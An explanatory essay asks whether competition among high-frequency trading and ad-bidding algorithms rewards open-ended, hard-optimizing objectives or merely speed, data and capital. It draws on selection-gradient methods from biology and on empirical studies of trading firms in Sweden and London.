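# Does competition among trading and ad-bidding algorithms select for how hard they optimize, or for speed, data and capital?

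## What are these algorithms competing for, and what could competition favor?

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which a firm's programs hold each position very briefly, trade in large volume and own little at the end of the day. In automated ad bidding, programs bid for advertising space in an auction each time someone opens a web page or an app. In both markets, rival firms' programs compete many thousands of times a day, with almost no human judgment in any single encounter.

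Some people infer from these markets that a program that always presses for more will beat one that settles for enough, and that competition would therefore eliminate AI systems designed to stop at "enough". Milton Friedman made a similar argument about firms in 1953, claiming that a process like natural selection helps to justify treating them as profit maximizers. Blume and Easley (2007) quote this claim in *Market Competition and Selection*. Armen Alchian had argued more cautiously in 1950 that firms need only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. He compared the market to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if every runner is loafing.

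### How an exchange matches orders

Many exchanges use a limit order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Each order commits its owner to trade up to a stated quantity at a stated price or better. The highest buy price in the book is the bid, the lowest sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, give an example with a bid of $1.50 and an ask of $1.53. If a new buy order arrives at $1.51, no seller accepts that price, so the order joins the list, the bid rises to $1.51 and the spread narrows to two cents. If the order is instead for three units at up to $1.55, the exchange matches it at once, starting with the sellers waiting at $1.53, who get that price, and the ask rises to $1.54. Economists call an order that trades on arrival a market order and one that waits a limit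 order. Gould and colleagues note that some practitioners call them "aggressive" and "resting" orders. A resting order may get a better price but may never trade. In market language, it provides liquidity and an aggressive order takes it.

When several orders wait at the same price, most exchanges fill the earliest one first, which favors faster traders. Some futures markets instead divide the incoming order among the waiting ones in proportion to their size, which favors traders who post large orders, even larger than they want filled. Which of two trading programs does better could therefore depend on the exchange's rule, even if neither program changes.

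### What a high-frequency trader does

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's consultation paper *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) lists the usual characteristics of these firms: very fast programs, servers close to the exchange's computers, very short holding periods, many orders that they cancel soon after sending, and a nearly flat position at the close.

Much of the business is quoting. A firm posts a buy order at the bid and a sell order at the ask, and earns the spread when other traders accept both. Many exchanges also pay a small rebate for orders that wait to be filled. The firm constantly revises its quotes, and the SEC estimated that this strategy can involve cancelling 90 percent or more of its orders.

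When news changes what a share is worth, rivals can profit by trading against a quote that its owner has not yet revised. Suppose a firm is offering shares at $1.53 when news makes them worth $1.56. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, and its rivals send messages to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so if a rival's message arrives first, the firm sells shares worth $1.56 for $1.53. Traders call this picking off, or sniping, a stale price.

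*The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes a study by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill of 43 days of messages to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. They counted about 71,000 of these races a day in FTSE 350 shares. The average race lasted 79 microseconds, from the first successful message to the first failed one, and brought in about two pounds. Budish, Cramton and Shim trace the contest to the exchange's rules in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They propose that exchanges collect orders and hold an auction at intervals, such as every tenth of a second, so that a lead of a few microseconds would seldom matter.

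Cross-market arbitrage exploits a gap between two prices that ought to move together. The SEC's example is an exchange-traded fund, whose shares trade like a stock, and the stocks it tracks. The trader buys whichever is cheaper, sells the other and keeps the difference. Because the trader wants to complete both trades before the gap closes, arbitrage mostly takes liquidity, whereas quoting mostly provides it. The SEC pointed out that an arbitrageur and a quoting firm can trade with each other and both profit, so firms can make money in this market with either aggressive or resting orders.

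### How an ad slot is sold

When someone opens a page with an empty ad slot, the slot triggers a request to an ad exchange, a marketplace that auctions single views of an ad. The exchange sends bidders a description of the view, and each bidder's software replies with an ad and a price, usually within about 100 milliseconds. The highest bid wins, and the ad appears with the rest of the page. *Feedback Control of Real-Time Display Advertising* (2016) describes these steps. Most bidders are demand-side platforms, companies that manage advertisers' campaigns and answer the exchange's requests by algorithm, according to *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016). The description they receive contains a broad range of data about the person, the device and the website, according to *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025).

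A trader who reaches a stale quote a microsecond after a rival gets nothing, whereas an ad bidder only has to meet the deadline. Price then decides among the bids that arrived in time.

Many advertisers no longer set their own bids. They give software called an autobidder a goal, a budget and often a target, and it works out a bid for each auction from a prediction of what the view is worth. The standard survey is *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google. The best way to bid depends on the payment rule. In what economists call a truthful auction, an autobidder does best by multiplying each predicted value by one constant. That formula is not optimal in a first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019. On September 2, 2026, a US federal judge let Google keep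 the exchange but imposed obligations that change how auctions for open-web display ads work, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026).

### Five things called "aggressive"

People use "aggressive" to mean at least five different things in these markets, and an argument that switches between them can seem to prove more than it does.

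- Taking liquidity. A pension fund that must own a share by the close buys at the ask and pays the spread. Its order is an aggressive order, whatever the fund's aims.
- Bidding high. The $1.51 order in the example above offers more than any other buyer does, yet it is a resting order.
- Taking risk. A trader puts half of its capital into one stock and holds it overnight without a hedge. High-frequency firms, which may take liquidity all day long, generally avoid this.
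- Searching hard for the best action. One firm runs fifty thousand versions of a quoting rule against past data and keeps the best; its rival tries three. This is optimization intensity: how thoroughly a system searches for the action that scores best on its objective.
- Having an aim with no stopping point. One program has instructions to increase profit however much it has already made, and another shuts down for the day once it has made $10,000. The program that shuts down has a bounded aim, an objective that calls for nothing more once the program reaches a target, a budget or a limit.

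The claim that competition eliminates "enough" concerns the last two together, meaning a system that searches hard and has an objective without a stopping point. That combination is called goal aggressiveness here. A system can have one part without the other. The $10,000 program might test fifty thousand rules to find the surest way to its target, while the open-ended one might run on a crude rule that nobody has tuned. These debates also involve satisficers, agents that accept any option that meets their aspiration level instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer selling the share in the example might accept the first bid above $1.49.

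### Other traits that might decide who wins

A program can also win for reasons other than its objective and its search, such as speed. Latency is the delay between a market event and the algorithm's response. The SEC split it into the time for data to reach the firm, the time to decide, the time for the firm's message to reach the exchange and the time the exchange takes to respond. It noted that being faster than competitors also matters, "even if only by a microsecond." Firms cut latency by renting space for their servers beside the exchange's computers (colocation). They also buy data feeds directly from each exchange, which generally deliver the same information sooner than the combined public feed.

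Capital lets a firm post larger orders and survive a run of losses. Fixed infrastructure (servers, network links, software that connects to many exchanges) costs about the same at any trading volume, which favors firms that trade more. If two autobidders use the same formula and budget, the one that better predicts who will click or buy will get more for its money.

Prediction is hard to classify as optimization, data or capital. A better forecast may come from more data or from a more thorough search for a good model, and the search requires computers, which cost money. Rich firms tend to have all of these advantages at once, so the traits that winners share cannot show which one made them win. That requires measuring the effect of each trait on success with the others held fixed, which biologists call a selection gradient.

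### What selection needs, and what it acts on

Competition makes a trait more common only if competitors differ in the trait, the difference affects how well they do, and the successful ones pass the trait on. In markets, money and imitation pass traits on, much as genes do in biology. Blume and Easley describe two routes through money: profitable firms grow by using their retained earnings while losing firms use theirs up, and losing firms also find it harder to raise capital from investors.

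Any of the conditions can fail. Competition can only select among behaviors that somebody has tried, as Blume and Easley stress. If no firm maximizes profit, no profit maximizer can come out on top. Likewise, if trading firms have never deployed programs with bounded aims, the absence of such programs today is no evidence that competition removed them. A trait can also become so common that it no longer gives any firm an advantage. Once every serious firm has its servers beside the exchange, colocation no longer separates one firm from another, although being a microsecond faster than the others still may. And a firm that made its money by luck has no trait behind its success to pass on.

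The strength of competition also matters. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that Alchian's loafing runners could not last. Where firms actively compete, he thought, only those that come close to the best possible position, by luck or skill, will earn enough to survive in the long run. What competition favors therefore depends largely on how close the leading competitors already are to the best possible performance, and on whether a small shortfall drives a firm out of business or only reduces its profit.

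Competition can select a setting, an algorithm, a firm or a design. An engineer might test ten constants for an autobidder to multiply its values by and keep the best. A firm might move capital from a strategy that loses money to one that earns it. A firm with an excellent algorithm can itself fail if its costs are too high. Firms can also copy a design from one another. The SEC reported that by 2010 fast proprietary firms had largely replaced the specialists who used to quote prices on exchange floors, changing a whole way of doing business.

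The answer can differ between these levels. A firm may last for decades while replacing its algorithms every month, so its survival is weak evidence of what any of them aims for. An autobidder may spread because the advertising platform offers it to every customer and it saves them work. Aggarwal and colleagues credit its adoption to simplicity as well as to better results, so its popularity only partly reflects how well it bids.

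### A maximizer under limits and an agent with a bounded aim

Autobidders have budgets and targets, and it is tempting to count them as systems that stop at enough. Mostly they are not. In the form that Aggarwal and colleagues give it, the problem for a value maximizer, a bidder that seeks the most value its constraints allow, is

$$\max \sum_j x_j v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j p_j \le B, \qquad \sum_j x_j v_j \ge \tau \sum_j p_j$$

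Here *v* is the value of winning auction *j*, *x* records whether the bidder wins it, and *p* is the payment. *B* is the budget, and *τ* is the return-on-spend target, the least value the advertiser will accept per dollar spent. The objective, to the left of "subject to", has no stopping point, and the limits are separate constraints. Aggarwal and colleagues remark that a value maximizer bidding optimally will often reach its budget or its return target, unless extra spending would bring it no more value. With a larger budget, it will usually buy more. Even the product called "target cost per acquisition" is an instruction to get as many sales as possible without exceeding a set average cost.

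A bounded aim has its limit built into the objective. An advertiser with a hundred concert tickets to sell might use software whose score rises with each sale up to the hundredth and then stays constant, so it stops at a hundred sales even with money left. Trading firms mostly resemble the limited maximizer. Many end the day with no net position, and US rules require broker-dealers to hold a minimum of capital, but their programs resume trading for profit the next morning.

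The two kinds can look identical from the outside. If the budget pays for exactly a hundred sales, both programs buy a hundred and stop. Unspent money doesn't prove a bounded aim, because a utility maximizer, which seeks value minus payment, also stops spending when the remaining ads cost more than they are worth to it. A program would reveal a bounded aim by passing up an ad worth more than its price when it had the money and was free to spend it.

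## How can one tell which trait competition rewards when several travel together?

Biologists who study natural selection also have to work out which of several shared traits caused some animals to do better than others, because an animal's traits vary together much as a trading firm's speed, data and capital do. Their methods work for firms and programs too.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

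In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. Selection for a trait means that having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection of a trait means only that organisms with the trait do better on average, whatever the cause.

In 1984, Elliott Sober used a toy to illustrate the difference between selecting things that have a trait and selecting them for that trait. As Luque (2016) describes it in *From Toys to Games*, balls of several sizes and colors start on the highest of four platforms, each with narrower holes than the one above it. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. A market might likewise reward speed alone and still end up full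 of firms that optimize hard.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, doubted that the distinction has any basis in nature when two traits always occur together. In his version of the toy, the holes are round and every round marble is red. He conceded that a green round marble would have passed too. Sober replied that nature, like the toy, has mechanisms, and that how they work determines which trait is the cause. So even if every fast trading firm also optimized hard, only one of the two traits could have earned the money, but records of those firms could not show which. To find out, somebody would have to create a fast firm that doesn't optimize hard, the equivalent of the green round marble.

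Sober adds that a claim about selection for a trait has to specify the environment. Being large is better than being small only in some environments. Similarly, how much a trading algorithm earns from being fast depends on the exchange's rule for filling orders.

The sieve can mislead because selection does not require anyone to fail. In Luque's simulation, a blue ball adds two copies of itself in each generation, a red ball adds one, and no ball disappears. By the seventh generation there were 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. Similarly, a trading firm that reinvests its profits can outgrow its rivals while all of them stay in business. A program with a bounded aim might therefore lose market share for years without being eliminated.

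### The Lande-Arnold equations

The biologists Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate a trait's own effect from the effects of the traits that accompany it. Their method starts from relative success, *w*, which is an individual's success divided by the population's average. For a trading firm, success could be its profit or its growth over a year. With two traits, the simplest version is

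$$w = \alpha + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \varepsilon$$

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the firm's two traits, each measured in standard deviations from the average firm. The constant *α* is the success of a firm that is average in both, and *ε* covers everything else that affects success, including luck. The two *β*s are the selection gradients. If *β*₁ is 0.5, a firm one standard deviation above average in the first trait has relative success 0.5 higher than a firm that is average in the first trait and has the same second trait.

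What an observer sees directly is the selection differential, *S*. It is the average of a trait after selection minus its average before, where the "after" average gives each firm a weight equal to its relative success. As Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, shows, this equals the covariance between the trait and relative success. Taking the covariance of both sides of the equation with *z*₁, and assuming that *ε* is unrelated to the traits, gives *S*₁ = *β*₁ + *rβ*₂, where *r* is the correlation between the traits. The differential on a trait is its own gradient plus whatever it picks up from the other trait. For any number of traits,

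$$S = P\beta \quad\text{and hence}\quad \beta = P^{-1}S$$

*S* is the list of differentials and *β* is the list of gradients. *P* is a matrix with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. When the traits are measured in standard deviations, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are correlations. *P*⁻¹, the inverse of *P*, undoes multiplication by *P*.

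### Speed and optimization intensity, worked through

Let the first trait be speed and the second optimization intensity, with a correlation of 0.6 across firms. Suppose that only speed matters, so that the gradients are 0.5 and 0. Then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The survivors are half a standard deviation faster than the firms that entered. They also search 0.3 standard deviations harder, although searching gave them no advantage. Someone who studied only the winners would see the pattern expected if competition selected for how hard firms optimize.

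Inverting the matrix recovers the truth. For two standardized traits the inversion comes down to two formulas:

$$\beta_1 = \frac{S_1 - rS_2}{1 - r^2} = \frac{0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.3}{0.64} = 0.5, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{S_2 - rS_1}{1 - r^2} = \frac{0.3 - 0.6 \times 0.5}{0.64} = 0$$

If intensity instead costs firms money, with a gradient of −0.1, the differential on speed falls to 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44, and the differential on intensity is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.20. The survivors still search harder than average, even though searching harder loses them money. The inversion again recovers the gradients, 0.5 for speed and −0.1 for intensity. In this example, the gradient on intensity would have to be below −0.3 for the survivors to search less hard than average.

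At a penalty of exactly 0.3, the winners would not differ from other firms in intensity, and an observer might conclude that intensity didn't matter. Something similar happens in water boatmen, insects whose males fight over females. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes a 2004 experiment by Candolin in which a large body helped males in these contests and large claws on the forelegs hurt them about as much. Large males also tend to have large claws, so males with large and small claws had about the same mating success.

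In Lande and Arnold's own data, the differential and the gradient for one trait have opposite signs. Arnold collected 94 bugs from the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive and 55 dead. In Holsinger's figures, which are in standard deviations, the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the whole sample (a differential of −0.06), yet the gradient on thorax size was +0.58, with a standard error of 0.19. A larger thorax helped a bug of a given wing length to survive. But thorax size and wing length had a correlation of 0.71, and the gradient on wing length was −0.74, so selection for shorter wings contributed about −0.53 to the thorax differential. Smaller contributions from two other traits make up the rest.

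The gradient of 0.5 in the trading example is large compared with those measured in nature. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, reports an average of 0.16 across thousands of published estimates, and possibly only 0.05 after allowing for sampling error.

### When the traits cannot be separated

The gradient shows which trait contributed to success, but the next generation of firms may still acquire the other one. Lande and Arnold distinguish selection, which happens within a generation, from the response to it, which depends on what offspring inherit. The change in the average from one generation to the next is Δ*z̄* = *Gβ*, where *β* is the gradient and *G* is like *P* but covers only the inherited part of the variation. Biologists call a change in one trait caused by selection on another a correlated response.

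Selection on one trait can cause much of the change in another. Arnold compared garter snakes from coastal California with inland ones, which have more body and tail vertebrae. Holsinger reports Arnold's estimate that about 49 percent of the difference in tail vertebrae came from selection on the number of body vertebrae. The estimate assumes that selection caused the whole difference and that *G* stayed constant.

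In a market, the counterpart of *G* is the set of traits that people pass on together when they copy or expand a successful firm. If newcomers copy winners wholesale, average intensity rises by about 0.3 standard deviations in the first trading example and by 0.2 in the second, even though intensity loses money there. If they copy only the servers and network links, intensity need not rise at all. The technology itself also ties some traits together. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), when the market charged language-model agents only for the text they generated, their accuracy collapsed along with their output.

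If a firm can give a design with bounded aims the same speed, data and capital as its rivals have, competition for speed puts no pressure on the design. Otherwise the design loses, even though nothing penalizes bounded aims as such.

It looks possible to separate speed and data from how hard a program optimizes. A rule that stops trading once the day's profit reaches $10,000 takes the computer almost no time to check, and a program with that rule can sit in the same colocation center and read the same feeds as one without it. Searching harder may make a program slower if it searches between receiving news and sending an order, but a search that engineers run overnight adds no latency. Capital is harder to separate because a program that stops early leaves its owner less profit to reinvest, though an owner with money from elsewhere could make up the difference.

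### When a middling amount does best

The equations so far assume that if some of a trait is good, more is better. Competition may instead favor an intermediate amount, and a squared term allows for that:

$$w = \alpha + \beta z + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma z^2 + \varepsilon$$

When *γ* is negative, the curve bends downward and peaks at *z* = −*β*/*γ*. If *z* is optimization intensity, *β* = 0.1 and *γ* = −0.2, the peak lies half a standard deviation above the average firm. A firm one standard deviation above average does no better than the average firm, and a firm two standard deviations above does worse. Yet the differential on intensity is still 0.1 if the trait follows a bell curve, so successful firms again look more intense than the rest, and a researcher who left out the squared term would conclude that more intensity is always better.

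Researchers often fail to double the coefficient on *z*² that statistical software reports, which is half of *γ*, and this mistake can hide such a peak. Stinchcombe, Agrawal and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Nonlinear Selection Gradients Using Quadratic Regression Coefficients*, contacted biologists who had published estimates of *γ* in the journal *Evolution* and found that 25 of 32 papers had not doubled the coefficient.

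They also show that failing to double the coefficients on the squared terms can change a conclusion. Suppose that software returns −0.10 on the square of each of two traits and −0.15 on their product. With the doubling, the surface is a peak, and any change in its traits makes a firm at the top do worse. Without the doubling, the surface looks like a saddle, on which a firm could keep doing better by having more of one trait and less of the other. The error would make a market that favors intermediate values of both traits appear to favor extreme ones.

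A negative *γ* may mean only that the curve is leveling off, with the calculated peak beyond any firm in the data, so it does not prove that firms can overdo a trait. Phillips and Arnold (1989) show such a case, which older usage would call directional selection but Lande and Arnold would count partly as selection for an intermediate value. A peak in intensity would mean only that moderate searching works best, and a program with an open-ended aim can also search moderately.

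### What evidence would isolate a gradient

**Regressions with controls.** A researcher can record the speed, data, capital, intensity and success of many firms and fit the equations above. The estimates become less precise as the traits become more correlated. A correlation of 0.6 between two traits makes the standard errors 1.25 times as large as for uncorrelated traits, and a correlation of 0.95 makes them more than three times as large. At a correlation of 1, as with Fodor's marbles, *P* has no inverse.

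The choice of controls also matters because one trait may work through another. In Svensson's example, body measurements affect how fast an animal feeds, and only feeding rate affects its fitness directly. Similarly, searching harder may raise profit only by improving forecasts. A regression that holds forecast quality fixed would then give search intensity a gradient of zero, even though more searching would raise profit. Holding capital fixed could likewise hide the benefit of open-ended aims if they help firms mainly by making them accumulate more capital.

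Biologists can best tell which of several linked traits is rewarded when they can change one by hand. Male widowbirds with long tails might attract more mates because of their tails, or because healthy males both grow long tails and attract mates. In 1982 Malte Andersson cut and glued tail feathers to make some tails longer and others shorter, and the males with lengthened tails attracted more mates. An exchange makes a similar change when it offers a faster colocation service, which speeds up some firms without changing their objectives. Researchers can compare the change in those firms' profits with the change at firms whose speed stayed the same. Because firms usually choose whether to buy the upgrade, researchers also have to check whether the buyers were already improving for other reasons. This kind of study measures how strongly competition rewards speed. It gives only indirect evidence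 about whether competition rewards harder optimization, by showing how much of the winners' advantage speed explains.

The organizers of a simulated market or trading competition can give every program the same delay, data and starting capital, so that none of these can explain who wins. To test the claim about bounded aims, they would also have to keep search effort the same and vary only the objective. Otherwise, a heavily tuned program with no stopping point might beat an untuned one with a profit target because of the tuning.

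A result found at one speed may not hold at another. For example, a better forecast of the next price may be worth a lot to a firm that can act on it first and nothing to a firm that always arrives second. Lande and Arnold's full equation allows for this by including a term for the product of two traits, so the value of one can depend on the level of the other.

Contests can also supply variation that the market lacks. Alan Grafen argued in 1988 that biologists who want to know what a butterfly's wing spots are for should add or remove spots rather than measure natural differences. Similarly, if no trading firm uses a program with a bounded aim, a regression can't estimate the effect of using one, so somebody has to build such a program and let it compete.

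### Missing traits and missing firms

A regression can separate only the traits that somebody measured, as Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out. Suppose success depends on speed, with a gradient of 0.5, and on staff skill, with a gradient of 0.4, but not on intensity. Nobody measures skill, which has a correlation of 0.5 with intensity and 0.3 with speed. If speed and intensity again have a correlation of 0.6, the regression gives the correct 0.5 for speed but 0.2 for intensity, because it attributes part of the effect of skill to intensity. For this reason, the biologists Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw argued in 1987 that a regression gradient is only a provisional hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

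Leaving out failed firms can mislead just as much. Arnold's bugs were informative because he collected the 55 dead ones along with the 39 living. Trading firms that close often leave no public record of how they traded, and lists of current firms omit them. Suppose 100 firms start with $1 million each and bet heavily; 60 lose everything and 40 double their money. Another 100 firms start with the same amount, trade cautiously and gain 10 percent each. Among the firms still in business, the heavy bettors have gained 100 percent and the cautious firms 10 percent. Counting the failures, the heavy bettors turned $100 million into $80 million, while the cautious firms turned theirs into $110 million.

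## What separates winners from losers in high-frequency trading?

Researchers have measured speed better than any other trait that might determine who makes money in high-frequency trading. They also have a theory of why speed should matter even among otherwise identical firms.

### Why the first message takes the whole prize

The theory comes from a model by Budish and colleagues. Suppose a firm is offering 1,000 shares at $1.53 when news makes them worth $1.56, so whoever buys them gains $30. Six firms with identical equipment, including this one, see the news at the same instant. The firm with the stale offer sends a cancellation, and the other five send orders to buy. Each of the six messages is equally likely to arrive first. Each of the five buyers therefore gains $5 on average, and the firm with the offer, which cancels in time once in six tries, loses $25 on average.

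A firm will post offers on those terms only if ordinary investors, who pay the spread, make up for the losses. If it earns $30 from them between one such piece of news and the next, it keeps $5, exactly what each buyer makes. More generally, let *I* be the number of shares that investors trade with the quoting firm in a day, *h* half the spread, *L* the day's total gains from picking off stale quotes, and *N* the number of equally fast firms. Quoting (on the left) and sniping (on the right) pay the same when

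$$Ih - \frac{N-1}{N}L = \frac{1}{N}L, \quad\text{so that}\quad Ih = L$$

A slow firm that always loses the race bears all of *L*, so it breaks even at the same spread. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses this to explain why slow firms can keep quoting alongside fast ones.

*L* depends on how often prices jump and by how much, and latency does not appear in the formula. If all six firms become ten times as fast, the stale offer is still worth $30 and still goes to one of them. If only one firm becomes faster, its average gain rises from $5 to $30, and the others have to match its speed to get their $5 back. Every firm therefore has a reason to buy speed, however fast the market already is. The sums can be large. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, cites a privately built cable, a $300 million project of 2010, that shortened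 the trip for data between Chicago and New York. Microwave links have since overtaken cables on such routes.

The model leaves out forecasting skill, since every firm in it sees the same news and immediately knows what the shares are worth. It shows that speed alone could separate winners from losers, but whether speed does so in a real market depends on how much of the trading consists of races to act on the same news.

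### Sixteen firms in Sweden

Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, had unusually good data for testing this. Sweden's financial regulator gave them a record of every trade in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014, across all trading venues, with the traders' names. They selected 16 self-described high-frequency trading firms that traded at least 10 million Swedish kronor (SEK) a day on at least 50 days. All 16 operated internationally, and none had its headquarters in Sweden. They calculated each firm's daily revenue as what it received for shares sold, minus what it paid for shares bought, plus the closing value of whatever it still held.

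The researchers could not measure latency inside the firms' computers, so they inferred it from trading behavior. They collected every case in which another trader accepted a firm's resting order and the firm reacted within a second by sending an aggressive order in the same stock on the same exchange. For each firm and month, they took the time that only one reaction in a thousand beat, which is close to the firm's fastest possible reaction. It ranged from 42 microseconds for the firm at the 10th percentile to half a second at the 90th.

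Firms outside the five fastest earned about SEK 10,894 (roughly $1,400) a day. The five fastest earned SEK 15,451 more, and the fastest firm earned a further SEK 24,639, for a total of about SEK 51,000, almost five times what the slower firms earned. These figures control for firms' inventories, holding times and share of aggressive orders. With only 16 firms, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the fastest firm's extra revenue runs from about SEK 600 to SEK 48,600, and the interval for the top five starts just below zero.

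A firm's speed rank mattered more than its absolute speed. In a regression without the ranks, longer latency went with clearly lower revenue, but once Baron and colleagues added the ranks, the effect of absolute latency was indistinguishable from zero. They got similar results when they measured speed by how often a firm was first in the queue at a new price, which doesn't require a clock.

Faster firms traded more, but their revenue per krona traded had no stable link to speed. Being among the five fastest firms was associated with about SEK 200 million more trading a day, and being the fastest with another SEK 280 million. There is some evidence that the top five also chose better trades, since prices moved about 16 percent further in the firm's favor in the ten seconds after an aggressive order from one of them. But they may only have reached the same trades sooner.

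A firm that trades often can profit steadily from a small edge on each trade. The chief executive of Virtu, one of the 16 firms, has said that 51 to 52 percent of its trades make money, yet its prospectus reported only one losing day in 1,238. If trades were independent, each won or lost the same amount, and 51.5 percent of them won, a firm making 100 trades a day would lose money on about 34 percent of days. With 10,000 trades a day, it would lose money on about one day in 770. Making the same trade more often therefore raises the firm's expected income and makes a losing day less likely.

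The results also fit the prediction that the prize does not shrink. The fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, and the rest of the top five almost caught up, but average revenue per firm showed no trend. Firms that earned more in one month also tended to earn more in the next. The coefficient between one month's revenue and the next was 0.63, where 1 would mean that the gaps between firms never changed and 0 that they were pure luck. New entrants in a stock were slower than established firms, earned less and were more likely to leave.

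Latency, the ranks, the other controls and differences between months together account for 26 percent of the variation in revenue. Chance explains some of the rest, and differences in skill or in how hard firms search for good strategies may explain some too.

All these figures are from the working paper. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Risk and return in high-frequency trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2018, in a 2019 journal issue), has the same conclusions about relative speed and faster connections but no numbers.

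### Two faster connections

Good firms may be both fast and profitable without their speed contributing much to their profits. The Stockholm exchange began selling a faster colocation service in March 2011 and another in September 2012. To test whether speed matters, Baron and colleagues compared the firms that moved up the speed ranking after these launches with those that moved down.

Daily revenue for the three firms that rose in the speed ranking went from SEK 9,537 before the upgrades to SEK 52,770 after them. For the four that fell, it went from SEK 31,557 to SEK 32,811. The first group's gain was about SEK 42,000 a day larger, close to the fastest firm's lead of about SEK 40,000 over firms outside the top five in the main regression. Revenue per krona traded again showed no significant difference.

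The paper calls the evidence suggestive because it covers only seven firms. The three risers started with far less revenue than the others, and firms that have just had a bad month tend to improve anyway. If the two groups are independent, the standard error of the difference between them can't be smaller than that of the risers' own change. The paper reports 6,533 for the difference and 14,841 for the risers' change, so one of the two numbers is probably mislabeled. The firms that bought the service may also have done so just when they had a new strategy that needed it.

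### Who wins the races in London

Trade records leave out the losers, because an order that arrives a microsecond too late produces no trade. Aquilina and colleagues instead used the messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange, which the British financial regulator obtained using its legal powers. These include the exchange's replies to firms that were too late to buy or cancel. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The exchange timestamped each message at the outer edge of its system, beyond which the firm could do nothing more to speed it up.

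In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Longer races pull the average up to the 79 microseconds mentioned earlier. For shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the hundred largest companies, races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume, or 44 percent when counting races of up to three milliseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the message that arrived slightly later won, because the exchange's gateways vary in how long they take to process messages.

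Six firms had 82 percent of the race wins and 87 percent of the losses, and the top three alone had 55 and 66 percent. The other firms had 18 percent of the wins but only 13 percent of the losses, so they won a larger share of the races they entered than the six leaders did, though they may have entered only races they expected to win. The leaders seem to stand out for being in nearly every race, much as the fast firms in Sweden stood out for how much they traded.

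The six leaders also differed in how they traded. Together they took about 80 percent of the liquidity that changed hands in races and provided about 42 percent of it. Four of them did a disproportionate share of the sniping, while the other two leaned more toward quoting, so a firm could be among the leaders without sending mostly aggressive orders.

Even races involve some judgment. The winner lost money within a second in about 20 percent of races, so a program that was better at telling real opportunities from false ones would have earned more at the same speed. About four-fifths of trading in these shares happened outside races, where forecasts and risk control may count for more. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prize for winning races is about £60 million a year in British shares and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The study doesn't show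 what share of these firms' total profits this represents.

### Data, connections and capital

Speed costs money, so the race could reward whoever has the most to spend. Baron and colleagues used the public filings of five trading firms and concluded that fixed costs, such as communications, data processing and equipment, were only 15 to 30 percent of total costs. But the percentages they then quote are shares of revenue, and the shares of total costs are higher. In 2014 Virtu's fixed costs were 17.7 percent of its trading revenue and its total trading costs were 60 percent, so fixed costs were about 30 percent of the total. At KCG, another large trading firm, the figures were 22.7 and 52.4 percent, which makes the share about 43 percent.

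Even so, more than half of both firms' costs were fees and financing, which rise with the amount a firm trades. Fixed costs as a share of revenue also showed no clear tendency to rise with revenue. This supports the claim that the top earners do not simply spend their extra revenue on technology.

The filings come from large and mostly successful firms, and a cost that is small for them could keep a newcomer out. Virtu spent about $69 million on communications and data processing in 2014. At GETCO, the same item rose from about $43 million to about $91 million as revenue fell from $955 million in 2009 to $527 million in 2012. The filings' cost categories also seem to leave out staff pay, since the catch-all category was only 0.8 percent of KCG's revenue in 2014, which seems too small to include it. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that skilled people may be the most important thing that firms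 pay for in the speed race. These people also search for better strategies, so staff pay would be the most useful cost for measuring how hard firms optimize.

Capital seems to matter less than speed. When Baron and colleagues divided each firm's revenue by the largest position it ever held, as a stand-in for the capital it needed, the fast firms still did better. In the filings, a year's trading revenue was 60 to 237 percent of a firm's capital, depending on the firm and how capital is measured, so a firm does not need a large fortune to start with. But a firm's largest position in Swedish stocks is a poor measure of how much its owners could spend on cables, and the regressions include no measure of that.

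Revenue among the Swedish high-frequency traders was concentrated from 2010 to 2014. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squares of the firms' shares, so one firm with all the revenue scores 1 and three equal firms score 0.33. The index stayed between 0.28 and 0.35, with no significant trend.

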